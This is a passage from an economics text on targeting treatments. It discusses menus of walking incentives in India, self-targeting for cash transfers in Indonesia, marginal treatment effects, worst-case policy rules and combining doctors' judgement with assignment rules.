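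Ida and colleagues also tested whether the act of choosing the rebate changed how households responded. They compared the distributions of outcomes across the arms and found no sign of such an effect.

### A menu of step targets in India

A planner can also let people choose between versions of a treatment. In *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (Dizon-Ross and Zucker, 2023), the treatment was a daily payment for meeting a walking target, offered to adults with or at high risk of diabetes or high blood pressure in Coimbatore, in southern India. An easy target suits people who walk little. People who already walk a lot would meet it without trying, so the planner would like to give them a harder one. But if every target pays the same, active people have a reason to ask for the easy one.

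The planner can get around this problem by using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people with private information. The planner offers a menu that pays more for harder targets, with the amounts set so that each kind of person does best by picking the option meant for them. Economists call such a menu incentive-compatible. The menu in Coimbatore paid 16 rupees a day for 10,000 steps, 18 for 12,000 and 20 for 14,000. Twenty rupees was about 29 US cents, or 11% of participants' average daily income.

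Consider two invented participants. One already walks 13,000 steps a day, and the other walks 8,000. The table values the effort of reaching each target in rupees:

| Target | Payment | Active walker: effort | Active walker: net gain | Inactive walker: effort | Inactive walker: net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 12,000 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 14,000 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 22 | −2 |

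The active walker picks the hardest target and walks 1,000 extra steps. The inactive walker picks the easiest and walks 2,000 extra. If all three targets paid 20 rupees, the active walker would gain 20 rupees from either of the lower targets and 19 from the highest, so the planner would pay that person to walk as usual.

To align people's aims with its own, the planner has to pay active walkers enough that they turn down the easy target. This costs the planner money, unlike the fee in the training example.

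Between 2019 and 2021, the researchers assigned 6,882 people at random to several groups. In the choice group, 970 people picked a target from the menu. In each of three fixed groups, everyone had the same target and earned 20 rupees for each day they met it. The main comparison was between the choice group and the 1,274 people whose fixed target was 12,000 steps, which the researchers had estimated in advance to be the best single target. A monitoring group of 207 people got a pedometer but no payments. The contracts lasted four weeks.

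BFI's *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2025), a brief from a research institute at the University of Chicago, reports these averages:

| Group | Steps per day | Payment per day (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 7,192 | 0 |
| Fixed target of 12,000 | 7,720 | 5.9 |
| Choice from the menu | 8,140 | 6.3 |

The fixed target added 528 steps a day, and the menu added another 420, about four minutes of brisk walking. The menu increased the programme's effect by 80%, while the difference in payments was small and not statistically significant.

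The estimate of 420 extra steps is imprecise. In the 2023 draft, it was 414 with a standard error of 202, so the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 800. The 80% increase is even less certain because it also depends on the effect of the fixed target. That effect was not statistically significant, and the monitoring group was too small to estimate it precisely. Under other reasonable specifications, the increase ranged from 60% to 106%.

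Comparisons with the other fixed targets were less clear. People with the menu walked about 320 more steps than those with a fixed target of 10,000 and about 240 more than those with a target of 14,000, but both differences could be due to chance. The menu cost less than the 10,000 target but led to higher payments than the 14,000 target, so a planner who puts a low value on each extra step might prefer the 14,000 target for everyone. That target does little for the people who walk least, though, while the menu helped them about as much as the easy target did.

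The analysis also departed from the original plan, which was to combine the choice group with a group that received a recommendation before choosing. That second group walked 334 fewer steps a day than the choice group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Combining them would have made the menu look less effective. Dizon-Ross and Zucker explain that the recommendation had unexpected effects, which made a combined estimate hard to interpret, and that a later phase of recruitment gave them enough people to study the menu alone. Both reasons are sensible, but the headline result deserves a little less weight than if the analysis had followed the plan.

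Among the fifth of people who had walked least before the programme, 80% chose the easiest target, compared with 20% of the fifth who had walked most. The planner wanted this pattern because hard targets produced more extra steps from active people and did not cost more.

People's choices also gave information about their future walking that their earlier walking did not. Everyone picked from the menu before learning their group, knowing that their choice might be put into effect. In the monitoring group, those who had picked harder targets went on to walk more than others with similar walking records, even though nobody paid them for it. One week with a pedometer is an imperfect guide to how much someone usually walks, and a person who had been ill that week would know that they usually walked more.

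Participants did not choose their targets for money alone. On a second menu, all three targets paid 20 rupees, so the easiest was the best deal, but a third of participants chose a harder one. Nine in ten had shown that they understood the terms. Some may have taken pride in a hard target or wanted to commit themselves to walking more. People who got their choice from this menu walked only 98 steps more than those with the fixed target of 12,000. Dizon-Ross and Zucker conclude that paying more for harder targets was crucial. Participants' choices support this conclusion, since active people were more likely to pick the easy target when it paid as much as the others. But the direct comparison of steps between the two menus was inconclusive.

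The experiment makes it possible to compare letting participants choose targets from a menu with assigning targets by covariates. The researchers used the fixed groups to work out what various assignment rules would have achieved, and gave another 990 people a target based on their measured walking in the week before.

A rule based on age, gender and health measurements did no better than giving everyone the same target. It did worse than the menu, and the difference was statistically significant by one method but not by another that allowed for uncertainty in building the rule. A rule that could use every available variable, including past steps, did about as well as the menu. The rule that the researchers actually used also did about as well, adding 463 steps compared with the menu's 414.

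So the menu's advantage is mainly practical. A planner who hands out pedometers for a week can measure the most important piece of private information and use it as a covariate, which leaves little need for a menu. The published paper, *Mechanism Design for Personalized Policy* (2026), reports that choice performs about as well as personalizing on many variables, but without the same data requirements. In the draft, people who chose before they had worn a pedometer sorted themselves about as well as those who chose afterwards, so the menu itself did not require collecting a baseline.

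People who know that their steps are being measured to set their target can walk less to get an easier one. This did not happen in Coimbatore, where people in the measured group seem, if anything, to have walked slightly more. Dizon-Ross and Zucker warn that this might not hold in a larger programme, where advice on how to beat the system could spread.

The need to keep collecting data would also make the measured rule less cost-effective at scale, according to J-PAL's *Exercise Incentives to Encourage Adults to Walk More in India*, a summary by a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. It reports that the menu cost between 0.11 and 1.01 rupees per 100 extra steps, including design and administration, compared with an estimated health benefit of 1.3 rupees. Among 1,520 people with blood-sugar data, every 1,000 extra daily steps lowered blood sugar by about 7 milligrams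 per decilitre, so the menu's extra 420 steps would imply a reduction of about 3. Blood pressure and body mass index did not change.

Unlike the Japanese study, the experiment did not test a rule that used covariates to decide who should get a menu. It came closest by recommending targets to some participants based on their recent walking. Among people who walked a moderate or large amount, those who received a recommendation were less likely to choose the recommended target than those who did not. Giving people the planner's information evidently does not ensure that it is combined with their own.

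### Making people apply for cash in Indonesia

People's choices about whether to apply for a benefit can also help a planner find those it is meant for. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Self-Targeting*, using Indonesia's conditional cash transfer programme, which aims to reach the very poor. In some villages, officials visited households, checked their assets and automatically enrolled those that qualified. In others, households had to apply before officials gave them the same asset test.

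Beneficiaries were substantially poorer when households had to apply. An asset test misses much of what determines how poor a household is, but the household knows a good deal about this. If better-off households are less inclined to spend a morning applying, the requirement keeps out some that would have wrongly passed the test.

Economists call a burden of this kind an ordeal. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier version of the paper by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, explains why an ordeal may not work. An hour spent applying costs a rich person more in lost earnings, but losing a smaller sum may hurt a poor person more. Whether the ordeal deters the rich person or the poor one depends on which effect is larger. It can also deter people for reasons unrelated to income, such as poor health or a lack of childcare.

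The researchers also made applying harder in some places by increasing the distance to the application site. This added to the burden on applicants without improving targeting beyond what the smaller hurdle had achieved. A full account of welfare would subtract the burden of applying, which falls on every applicant, including the poor people whom the programme is meant to reach.

This experiment measured need, not the effect of treatment. Self-selection brought in poorer households, as intended, but the experiment does not show whether the households that applied gained more from the cash than those that did not apply. In the Kenyan trial of cash transfers, the neediest households were not the ones whose consumption rose most, so a planner interested in effects could not assume that a similar hurdle would help.

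### Electricity plans that people can turn down

*Selection on Welfare Gains* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2023) examined selection on effects more directly. Japanese households were offered an electricity plan whose price rose when supply was expensive. Unlike the rebate, this kind of plan can leave a household with a higher bill. According to Ida and colleagues' later paper on the rebate, 16% joined without an incentive, less than half the share that joined the rebate programme.

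The researchers randomly varied how much they paid households to join the plan, and compared those that signed up under different payments. A higher payment draws in households that would have declined a lower one, so the comparison shows how these more reluctant households respond to the plan's prices. The households most responsive to price were the most likely to join. They also produced the largest gains, because the plan aims to get households to shift their use away from expensive hours.

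A household that can easily run its washing machine at night saves money on the plan and also lowers the power system's costs, so the price gives households a private reason to sort themselves as the planner wants. Ito, Ida and Tanaka then used simulations to work out the best payment for joining, which varies with a household's observed characteristics. A payment that is too low leaves out households that would produce gains, while one that is too high attracts households that join for the money and hardly change their behaviour.

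The results are less informative about the effects of compulsion than those of the rebate experiment, because a household that turns down every payment offered never faces the new prices. Its response can only be estimated with a model.

### Using the first round to plan the second

A planner who treats people more than once can learn from what they do the first time. In *Dynamic Targeting*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) tested this with another electricity rebate. The trial involved 2,400 Japanese households and two treatment periods, according to a BFI summary. Static targeting uses only information from before the programme, such as household size and past electricity use, while dynamic targeting also uses what happened in the first period to decide whom to treat in the second.

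Dynamic targeting produced nearly twice the welfare gain of static targeting and more than five times that of policies that treated everyone alike. A household's response to the first rebate reveals some of its private information, even though the planner offers no choice. In the training example, the equivalent would be giving each applicant a trial week before deciding who gets the full course.

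In a revised version of their paper, *Dynamic Targeting*, Ida, Ishihara and colleagues list habit formation as another source of the gain, alongside learning. A household that has saved electricity once finds it easier to do so again. The planner may then want to treat some people early for the treatment's later effect on them, even if their first response is small.

A household may change its behaviour if it knows that behaviour will affect its next assignment. If only households that save a lot in June get a rebate in August, some will make a special effort in June that they would not keep up. The researchers studied how such anticipation affects the welfare gains. The planner in Coimbatore would face the same difficulty if people walked less to get an easier target, although the rebate goes to households that save more.

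### What decides whether choice helps

Letting people choose helped in these experiments when acting in their own interest also served the planner's. A household that can cut its electricity use earns a larger rebate, and an active walker earns more by taking a harder target. The planner had set the prices in both cases. When the three step targets paid the same, the planner gained little from letting people choose.

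The alignment between choice and gains can hold in one part of the population and fail in another. In one programme that offered every household the same rebate, letting households choose appeared to work for under half of them. In the group that the rule would enrol, the gains would have come from the households that did not sign up. Higher prices for everyone might not have fixed this, since those households were already passing up free money. If inertia kept them out, automatic enrolment is better.

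People also need to understand what they are choosing between. Dizon-Ross and Zucker discuss two earlier experiments in which offering a choice of incentives had negative effects. In one, people who were trying to be more active could choose between an ordinary reward and a scheme with a larger reward for success and a penalty for failure. The researchers had predicted that people would choose badly. In the other, students could choose between a steady payment for meditating and one that paid only for meditating three days in a row. Few students seem to have sorted themselves by type, perhaps because it is hard to work out in advance what a streak is worth. Mexico City's pawnshop customers faced a simpler decision, but most turned down a contract that would probably have saved them money.

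The effort required to apply also affects who takes part. A modest application requirement improved targeting in Indonesia, but a burdensome one was associated with negative selection on gains in the school system that Campos and colleagues studied. Whether a requirement screens out the right people depends on who finds it hardest to meet, and a planner can seldom know this without trying it.

Small changes to an offer can also affect what people choose. In Coimbatore, moving from the main menu to equal payments changed the reward for the easiest target by only four rupees, about six US cents. This lowered the share choosing the hardest target from 18% to 13% among people who saw only that menu first. The drop came from the more active walkers, whom the planner most wanted to keep on hard targets.

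## Observational studies: hidden selection and what instruments reveal

Few planners have an experiment that offered people a choice, but many have records of a programme that people have been free to join for years. These records can cover a whole population making real decisions, which few trials do. However, people used private information to decide whether to join, which biases any simple estimate of the programme's effects.

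### How private information misleads the planner

In group B of the training example, a third of the members gain $300 after costs and two thirds lose $300, so the average effect is a loss of $100. Suppose that everyone chooses correctly, and that the members who gain are more able and would earn $12,000 without training, while the others would earn $10,000.

In the agency's records, people who took the course average $12,300 net of its cost, and people who did not average $10,000. An agency that assumes unconfoundedness concludes that training adds $2,300 and makes it compulsory for the group. This leaves the group $100 per member worse off than if no one were trained, and $200 per member worse off than if people chose for themselves, because their own choices gained $100 per member over training no one.

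Training caused only $300 of the $2,300. The participants would have earned the other $2,000 anyway. The knowledge that made people's choices good also biased the comparison. More data would not remove this bias, and neither would doubly robust scores, which adjust only for differences in x.

The bias can also make a programme that attracts disadvantaged people look harmful when it helps them. If the members who gain would earn only $9,000 without training, participants earn $9,300 on average and training appears to lower earnings by $700.

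### Ranking people by reluctance

An instrument is something that changes how many people take a treatment, is unrelated to their hidden traits, and affects their outcomes only through the treatment. Distance to a training centre might qualify, but not if ambitious people moved to be near the centre or if the centre stood in a part of town with better jobs.

Imagine the members of a group in a line from the keenest to the most reluctant, and let u be a person's place in the line, from 0 to 1. In a district where 40% enrol, the participants are the people with u below 0.4. The marginal treatment effect is the average effect among people with the same covariates and the same place in the line:

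MTE(x, u) = E[W(1) − W(0) | x, u].

Anders Björklund and Robert Moffitt introduced the idea in 1987, and James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil later showed how to estimate it with an instrument. The agency compares whole groups, participants and non-participants together, across districts with different take-up. In this invented example, the group is otherwise the same everywhere:

| Share who enrol | Mean net earnings of the whole group | Average effect among those who join at this step |
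|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | – |
| 20% | $10,100 | $500 |
| 40% | $10,140 | $200 |
| 60% | $10,120 | −$100 |
| 80% | $10,040 | −$400 |
| 100% | $9,900 | −$700 |

When take-up rises from 20% to 40%, the group's mean welfare rises by $40. A fifth of the group changed what they did, so they gained an average of $40 / 0.2 = $200 each. If take-up varies continuously, the marginal treatment effect is the slope of mean welfare plotted against the share who enrol.

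The effects in the last column fall as take-up rises, so people who are keener to enrol gain more. This is called positive selection on gains. If the effects rose with take-up, the people with the most to gain would be the least likely to enrol. If the effects stayed level, either everyone would have the same expected gain, or people would not know their own gains or would not act on them.

The same column gives the effects among takers and non-takers that a three-arm experiment measures. In a group where 40% enrol, takers gain $350 on average and non-takers would lose $400, so the agency should let people in the group choose. It should not pay people to raise take-up further, because the next fifth to join would lose $100 each.

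### Selection on gains and its reverse

Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, found that among white men in an American survey that began in 1979, those whose hidden traits made them more likely to attend college also gained more from it. A conventional estimate of the return, which averages over the men whose attendance the instruments changed, was 0.095 in log wages, or about 10% higher wages for each year of college. A policy that slightly raised everyone's chance of attending by the same proportion would draw in men with a return of only 0.015, or 1.5%.

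Carneiro and colleagues conclude that such a policy would send people to college who should not go. Their measure leaves out tuition, which would strengthen that conclusion, and any benefits besides wages, which would weaken it. The 1.5% figure also applies only to one particular policy. A fixed tuition subsidy would attract different students, whose returns might be higher or lower.

Studies of younger children have found the reverse. Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues, who wrote an introduction to marginal treatment effects for applied economists in 2016, applied the method to child care in Germany in 2018. They found that children from disadvantaged families were less likely to attend but gained more. Christopher Walters reported a similar pattern for charter schools in Boston, as did Campos and colleagues for the school system that required families to apply.

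One possible reason is that college students choose for themselves and keep the higher wages, whereas parents choosing a school or nursery may care about things other than test scores. The families whose children would gain most may also find it hardest to apply. The direction of selection matters for policy. With positive selection, newcomers gain less than existing participants, so a planner who extrapolates from participants will expand a programme too far. With negative selection, the planner may not expand it enough.

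### From marginal effects to assignment rules

Averaging the marginal effects over the whole line, from the keenest person to the most reluctant, gives the conditional effect:

τ(x) = ∫₀¹ MTE(x, u) du.

The five effects in the table average −$100. In *Welfare Analysis via Marginal Treatment Effects*, Sasaki and Ura (2024) write the planner's welfare function using this kind of average, an integral of marginal effects, instead of a difference in means, which hidden selection would bias. The planner can then search a policy class for the best rule, as in empirical welfare maximization. If the planner knew the marginal effects, worst-case regret would fall at the usual rate of √(v/n). In practice it can fall more slowly because the planner has to estimate them.

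Tracing the whole curve requires an instrument that moves take-up from 0% to 100% among people with the same covariates. Few instruments come close. The one Carneiro and colleagues used did not, so they estimated the effects of small policy changes instead of large ones.

Suppose take-up in the training example varies only between 20% and 60% across districts. The agency can then estimate only two of the five effects, $200 and −$100. A straight line through them matches the other three effects in the table and gives an average loss of $100. But if the effect is $500 for the keenest fifth and stays at −$100 for the most reluctant 40%, the average is a gain of $80. The agency's data fit both cases equally well, but if it must treat everyone alike, it should train no one in the first case and everyone in the second.

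Sasaki and Ura fill the gap by assuming a formula for the curve, which has the same shape in every group and moves only up or down with covariates. A more cautious response is to report the range of effects the data allow. Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Partial Identification of Policy-Relevant Treatment Effects with Instrumental Variables via Optimal Transport*, propose a method for calculating this range that uses more of the information in the distribution of outcomes than earlier methods did.

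The method also requires a single ranking of people by their reluctance to take the course. No such ranking exists if moving the centre across town makes the course more convenient for some people and less so for others. Studies that use the strictness of randomly assigned judges as an instrument face the same problem, because they have to assume that a judge who is stricter than a colleague in one case is never more lenient in another. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) cites evidence that judges frequently violate this condition.

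Sasaki and Ura used the eligibility lottery in the JTPA job training trial as an instrument for taking part. Almost nobody enrolled without being eligible, and about two thirds of eligible people enrolled. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence of how training would affect the third who turned it down, and estimates of those effects come from the assumed formula.

| Policy | Gain per person, cost ignored | Gain per person after costs |
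|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | $1,857 to $1,875 | $1,121 to $1,139 |
| Best rule by education and past earnings | $1,992 to $1,996 | $1,336 to $1,339 |

The best rule trains 91% of people if costs are ignored and 85% if they are included. Sasaki and Ura tested the rule on data they had not used to choose it, which makes the gain of about $200 from targeting more credible. The ranges reflect different choices within the formula and do not include sampling error.

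These gains are larger than Kitagawa and Tetenov's because they are calculated on the assumption that everyone assigned to training takes it. Under that assumption, the $774 that Sasaki and Ura subtract is too low, because it is the cost per eligible person. Jin and colleagues use $1,216, the cost per actual participant, and at that cost training everyone would gain only about $650.

### A planner who worries about the worst off

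*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026) extends this approach to planners who care about more than the average. In its main example, the planner maximizes average welfare among the worst-off fraction β of the population. The criterion uses each person's predicted welfare, so it ignores bad luck among people with the same characteristics.

The data, which David Card first used in 1995, cover 3,010 young American men. The treatment is finishing college, the outcome is log hourly wages in 1976, and the instrument is whether a man's county had a four-year college in 1966. Again the estimated effects were larger for men more inclined to attend. Burgh and Melo then asked whom a planner should subsidize with enough money for half of the men:

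| | Planner maximizes the average | Planner maximizes the average of the bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Black men treated | 83% | 99.9% |
| Share of other men treated | 40% | 35% |
| Share of Southern men treated | 56% | 79% |
| Mean log wage, all men | 6.89 | 6.81 |
| Mean log wage, bottom quarter | 6.28 | 6.45 |

Giving priority to the worst off raises predicted wages in the bottom quarter by about 19% and lowers the overall average by about 7%. Although the planner gives Black men no extra weight, they receive more places because their predicted wages without college are lower. In the JTPA data, the same change of objective did not change who should be trained.

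Burgh and Melo also constructed a naive planner who assumes unconfoundedness. This planner's estimates of wages without college had a correlation of 0.88 with theirs, but the estimates of gains had a correlation of only 0.003. The two planners treated a quarter of the men differently. Burgh and Melo conclude that a planner who ignores hidden selection can identify who is badly off but not who would benefit.

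The numbers are weak support for that conclusion. The instrument barely affects college completion, and its F-statistic, a measure of strength, is 3.9, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. The estimated gains are implausibly large. They would nearly triple the wages of the average Black man in the sample and almost double those of the average non-Black man. The naive planner's gains are individual doubly robust scores, which include each man's luck and so would correlate poorly with anything, even if unconfoundedness held. At least one set of estimates must be badly wrong, but the low correlation does not show which.

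Protecting a smaller group also makes the rule harder to learn. Burgh and Melo's bound on regret grows in proportion to 1/β, so it is four times as large for the bottom quarter as for the whole population. The bound treats the marginal effects as known, so it leaves out the error in estimating them, which is probably the largest source of error in this application.

### Bounding hidden selection without an instrument

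Many datasets contain no credible instrument. The planner can then use Jin and colleagues' Λ, a limit on how far hidden traits can shift a person's odds of taking the treatment. If half of a group enrols and Λ is 2, any one member's chance of enrolling could be from a third to two thirds.

This limit bounds the unobserved outcomes. Suppose half of a group took a course. Equal numbers of participants earn $6,000, $9,000 and $12,000 after costs, averaging $9,000. Equal numbers of non-participants earn $5,000, $8,000 and $11,000, averaging $8,000. The naive effect, the difference between these averages, is a gain of $1,000.

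If Λ is 2, people who would earn a given amount with training can be up to twice as common, or half as common, among non-participants as among participants. In the worst case, those who would earn $6,000 are twice as common and the rest are half as common. The non-participants would then average $7,500 with training, and the mean for the whole group, if everyone trained, would be $8,250. The same steps give the other limits:

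| Policy | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | $8,250 | $9,750 |
| Train no one | $7,250 | $8,750 |
| Let people choose, as now | $8,500 | $8,500 |

What the planner should do depends on the criterion. Jin and colleagues study two main ones:

- **Worst-case welfare** compares the lowest possible means. It trains everyone, because $8,250 is more than $7,250.
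- **Worst-case improvement** trains a group only if training must raise the mean. Here it might lower the mean from $8,750 to $8,250, so the planner trains no one.

If the planner may also let people choose for themselves, a planner who maximizes worst-case welfare will let them, because $8,500 is the highest of the three guaranteed figures. A planner who minimizes worst-case regret and can use a lottery would train 83% of the group, because the possible gain of $2,500 is five times the possible loss of $500. So the same data and Λ can support four different policies.

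To build a rule for many groups, the planner estimates these bounds with a version of doubly robust scores and searches a policy class. Jin and colleagues prove that regret in worst-case welfare falls at the √(v/n) rate. This result does not limit how far the rule's actual welfare can be below the maximum.

The planner cannot estimate Λ, the limit on how much hidden traits can change the odds of treatment, from the data, because nobody recorded those traits. Jin and colleagues suggest leaving out each observed covariate in turn and measuring how much the predicted odds of treatment change. If omitting family income can change the odds by a factor of 3.6, the planner might allow hidden traits to change them by as much. This gives a sense of scale, but a hidden trait could matter more than any recorded one. When an instrument is available, the planner can instead pick the Λ that makes the bounds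 about as conservative as those the instrument implies.

### Job training and Head Start

Jin and colleagues applied both rules to the JTPA data, using who took part instead of who won the lottery. At Λ = 1 (no hidden selection), the rules assign training to nearly everyone, covering people with more than 7.5 years of education and past earnings below $40,800. At Λ = 2, the worst-case welfare rule assigns training only to people with at least 10.5 years of education and earnings below $35,144. The worst-case improvement rule assigns training to almost nobody once Λ reaches 1.5.

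Jin and colleagues used the lottery to calibrate Λ against an instrument, which gave 4.5 for the welfare rule and 2.5 for the improvement rule. Neither rule is of much use at those values, because from Λ = 2.5 upwards the welfare rule covers only about 5% of people and the improvement rule covers almost none. The more selective rule at Λ = 2 therefore allows for less hidden selection than their calibrated values do.

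The preschool programme Head Start is a harder case because there is no instrument in the data. The sample contains 3,826 children, of whom 755 attended Head Start, 2,020 went to other preschools and 1,051 went to none. The outcome is the child's score on a vocabulary test. Jin and colleagues limited the planner to rules with two levels of yes-or-no questions about family income, the mother's score on an aptitude test, and the child's weight at birth and on entering preschool.

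If the planner assumes unconfoundedness, the best rule sends no child to Head Start and sends poor children to other preschools, which charge tuition. This result could arise because Head Start families face difficulties that the survey did not record. Their children would then score lower wherever they went, and the planner would wrongly attribute the lower scores to Head Start.

For any Λ from 1.5 to 4, the worst-case welfare rule assigns Head Start to children from poorer families whose mothers scored very low on the test. These are 5.1% of children when Λ is 1.5 and 7.6% at the calibrated value of 3.6. The rule assigns most other children to no preschool.

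Jin and colleagues point out that the new rule fits Head Start's mission. That makes it easier to accept, but it is not evidence that poor children gain more than others. The worst-case welfare rule inherently favors treatments that many similar children already receive, because the planner then has fewer unseen outcomes to assume the worst about. Poor children attend Head Start more often than others, which may partly explain the result.

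### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

A planner who assumes the worst about every unseen outcome may withhold treatments that would probably help. In the JTPA trial, eligibility raised average earnings, but the improvement rule would assign training to almost nobody.

Jin and colleagues' own simulations support the objection. In the simulated data, hidden traits could change the odds of treatment by a factor of about 4.5. The improvement rule achieved its highest average welfare when the planner assumed a factor of 2.7. When the planner assumed a factor above the true value, the improvement rule became too cautious and the welfare rule did better.

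Jin and colleagues reply in part that tighter bounds remove unnecessary caution. An earlier method, which Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou published in 2021, used looser bounds than the assumptions required, and in the simulations it withdrew treatment much faster as Λ rose. They also advise planners to look at the results for a range of values of Λ, since a recommendation that holds only at 1.1 deserves little trust.

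The improvement rule treats "no training" as the default, but a planner can use any existing policy as the default instead. The planner then keeps the current decision for a group unless the bounds show that changing it would help. A programme that already treats everyone would therefore continue treating a group when the bounds are inconclusive, rather than stop.

Minimax regret is less cautious still, because it weighs possible gains against possible losses. An earlier minimax-regret rule, based on the JTPA lottery, trains about 96% of people. Jin and colleagues dismiss it as offering little guidance on whom to select. But if most people would gain from training, a rule that trains most people is the right one.

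When Jin and colleagues add free choice as an option, the worst-case welfare rule assigns it to nearly everyone. In the JTPA data, 98.5% of people are left to choose at Λ = 1.5. In the Head Start data, free choice is assigned to 91% of children at Λ = 1.5 and 96% at Λ = 2 and above. Even modest concern about hidden selection therefore means that these data alone justify almost no mandates.

This result is about what the planner does not know, and it does not mean that families choose well. If the families with most to gain stay away, as in German child care, letting families decide misses the children whom the programme would help most.

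## Programmes in use: professionals' knowledge and changed behaviour

Once a planner puts a rule into practice, professionals have to apply it and the public learns how it works. Doctors, judges and caseworkers see things about each person that the rule leaves out. The people they serve may change their recorded characteristics to get a treatment they want.

### A guideline and what it leaves out

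Clinical practice guidelines recommend treatments for patients with given characteristics. They have no legal force, but Manski and Sheshinski consider them close to compulsory. An insurer may pay only for care that follows the guideline, and following it helps a doctor defend against a malpractice claim.

Their example concerns American women at risk of breast cancer. A doctor can choose routine surveillance, usually an examination and a mammogram every year or two, or a more aggressive option such as more frequent mammograms. Extra mammograms don't prevent cancer but can catch it earlier, though they expose women to more radiation. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommends routine surveillance if a woman's predicted chance of invasive cancer in the next five years is below 1.7%, and a more aggressive option if it is higher.

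The prediction comes from a National Cancer Institute tool with eight inputs:

- a history of breast cancer, or of chest radiation for Hodgkin lymphoma
- a BRCA mutation or a related genetic syndrome
- current age
- age at first period
- age when her first child was born
- the number of first-degree female relatives (mother, sisters and daughters) with breast cancer
- the number of breast biopsies
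- race or ethnicity

Most of this list comes from a 1989 study of white women who had annual examinations. The tool leaves out several facts that a doctor can learn by asking: how many such relatives a woman has, how old they were when they fell ill, whether her aunts or grandmothers had cancer, whether she drinks heavily, and whether she is of Ashkenazi Jewish descent, which makes a BRCA mutation more likely.

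Let h be the harm that extra surveillance does to a woman who will not get cancer, and b the benefit to one who will. If p is her chance of cancer, extra surveillance is worthwhile when p × b exceeds (1 − p) × h, or equivalently when

p > h / (h + b).

A threshold of 1.7% is right if b is about 58 times h.

Suppose the tool estimates a risk of 1.5% for a group of women, but half of them have a true risk of 0.6% and the other half, whose relatives fell ill young, have a risk of 2.4%. The guideline puts them all under routine surveillance. A doctor who asks about the relatives could identify the women who need more surveillance. As with applicants' beliefs about finishing a course, errors in the doctor's estimates matter only if they put a woman on the wrong side of the threshold.

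### Statistical prediction and clinical judgement

Psychologists have compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas since the 1940s. As Manski and Sheshinski summarize this research, the formulas consistently predict better when both use the same information. They usually still predict better when the clinician has more information, for example from an interview. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl concluded that the extra information often does not narrow the gap at all, and later studies have largely agreed.

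Manski and Sheshinski accept that this casts doubt on clinical judgement, but they give two reasons why it does not settle whether doctors should follow guidelines. First, the studies compared predictions of illness, while a good decision also depends on how much the patient minds each outcome. Second, most of them used yes-or-no predictions, which show only whether the clinician thinks illness more likely than not. A doctor who puts a woman's risk at 1% and one who puts it at 3% would both answer "no" and get the same score, even though they would choose different care under the 1.7% threshold. As with other mandates, Manski and Sheshinski conclude that the better option depends on the setting.

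### Asking the doctor first

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, propose combining recorded data with the doctor's judgment. Before the rule assigns a treatment, the doctor says what she would do if the decision were hers, and the rule uses her answer as one more covariate. Her answer may reflect a patient's pallor or frailty, which the database doesn't record, and she doesn't have to explain it.

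The table below uses invented numbers for three equally large age groups of patients whom a doctor might admit to intensive care. Effects on survival are in percentage points, and the last three columns show lives saved per 100 patients compared with admitting nobody.

| Age | Share the doctor would admit | Effect among them | Effect among the rest | Best rule by age | Follow the doctor | Use age and the doctor's answer |
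|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | +5 | −2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 to 70 | 20% | +6 | +4 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Over 70 | 50% | −3 | +2 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| All | | | | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |

For the youngest patients, the hospital should do what the doctor intends. In the middle group, it should admit everyone, because the patients she would turn away would benefit too. In the oldest group, it should do the opposite of what she intends. A planner can reverse intentions in this way if it learns them first, but when people choose for themselves, it can only impose a mandate on the whole group.

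If the effects are known, the combined rule can't do worse than the doctor or the rule by age, because its options include following either one. It beats the rule by age when, in at least one group, the best treatment differs between the patients she would admit and those she wouldn't. It beats the doctor when, in at least one group, another rule does better than following her intention. If unconfoundedness holds in the hospital's records, her intention adds no information about effects beyond the recorded covariates, and the combined rule is the same as the ordinary one. An analyst who relies on unconfoundedness therefore can't also say that doctors' private observations improve their choices.

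**Learning the effects.** The hospital can estimate the effects without asking about intentions in a trial. Suppose a trial shows that 80% of patients under 50 survive if the hospital admits them all. In ordinary care, doctors admit 60% of such patients, and 78% of those survive. The survival rate that the other 40% would have if admitted is then

(80% − 0.6 × 78%) / 0.4 = 83%.

If 85% of these patients survive in ordinary care, admitting them would lower their survival rate by 2 percentage points. The trial and the records have to cover the same patient population. A trial with a third arm, in which doctors decide whom to admit, meets this condition by design.

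**Intensive care in Britain.** Stensrud and colleagues applied the method to resampled data on 13,011 patients with deteriorating health at 48 British hospitals in 2010 and 2011. Doctors had admitted 81% of them to intensive care within four hours. There was no trial, so the researchers used bed occupancy as an instrument. They estimated survival over seven days:

| Policy | Survival | 95% interval |
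|---|---|---|
| What happened | 86% | 85% to 86% |
| Rule using age, sex and an organ-failure score | 93% | 40% to 100% |
| Rule that adds the doctor's decision | 97% | 77% to 100% |
| Rule that also adds bed occupancy | 98% | 77% to 100% |

Knowing occupancy may help because it makes the doctor's decision more informative. If doctors admit everyone on quiet days but only the most severe cases on busy days, an admission on a busy day is stronger evidence that the patient is severely ill.

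The estimates are in the order that the theory predicts, but they are weak evidence. All three rules might save fewer patients than the doctors did, and Stensrud and colleagues warn against strong conclusions. A rise in survival from 86% to 97% would mean preventing almost four fifths of the deaths by changing only who gets a bed within four hours, which is hard to believe. Some patients also missed prompt admission because no bed or staff were available, so the records reflect shortages as well as doctors' judgement. Asking a doctor what she would do might capture her judgement alone.

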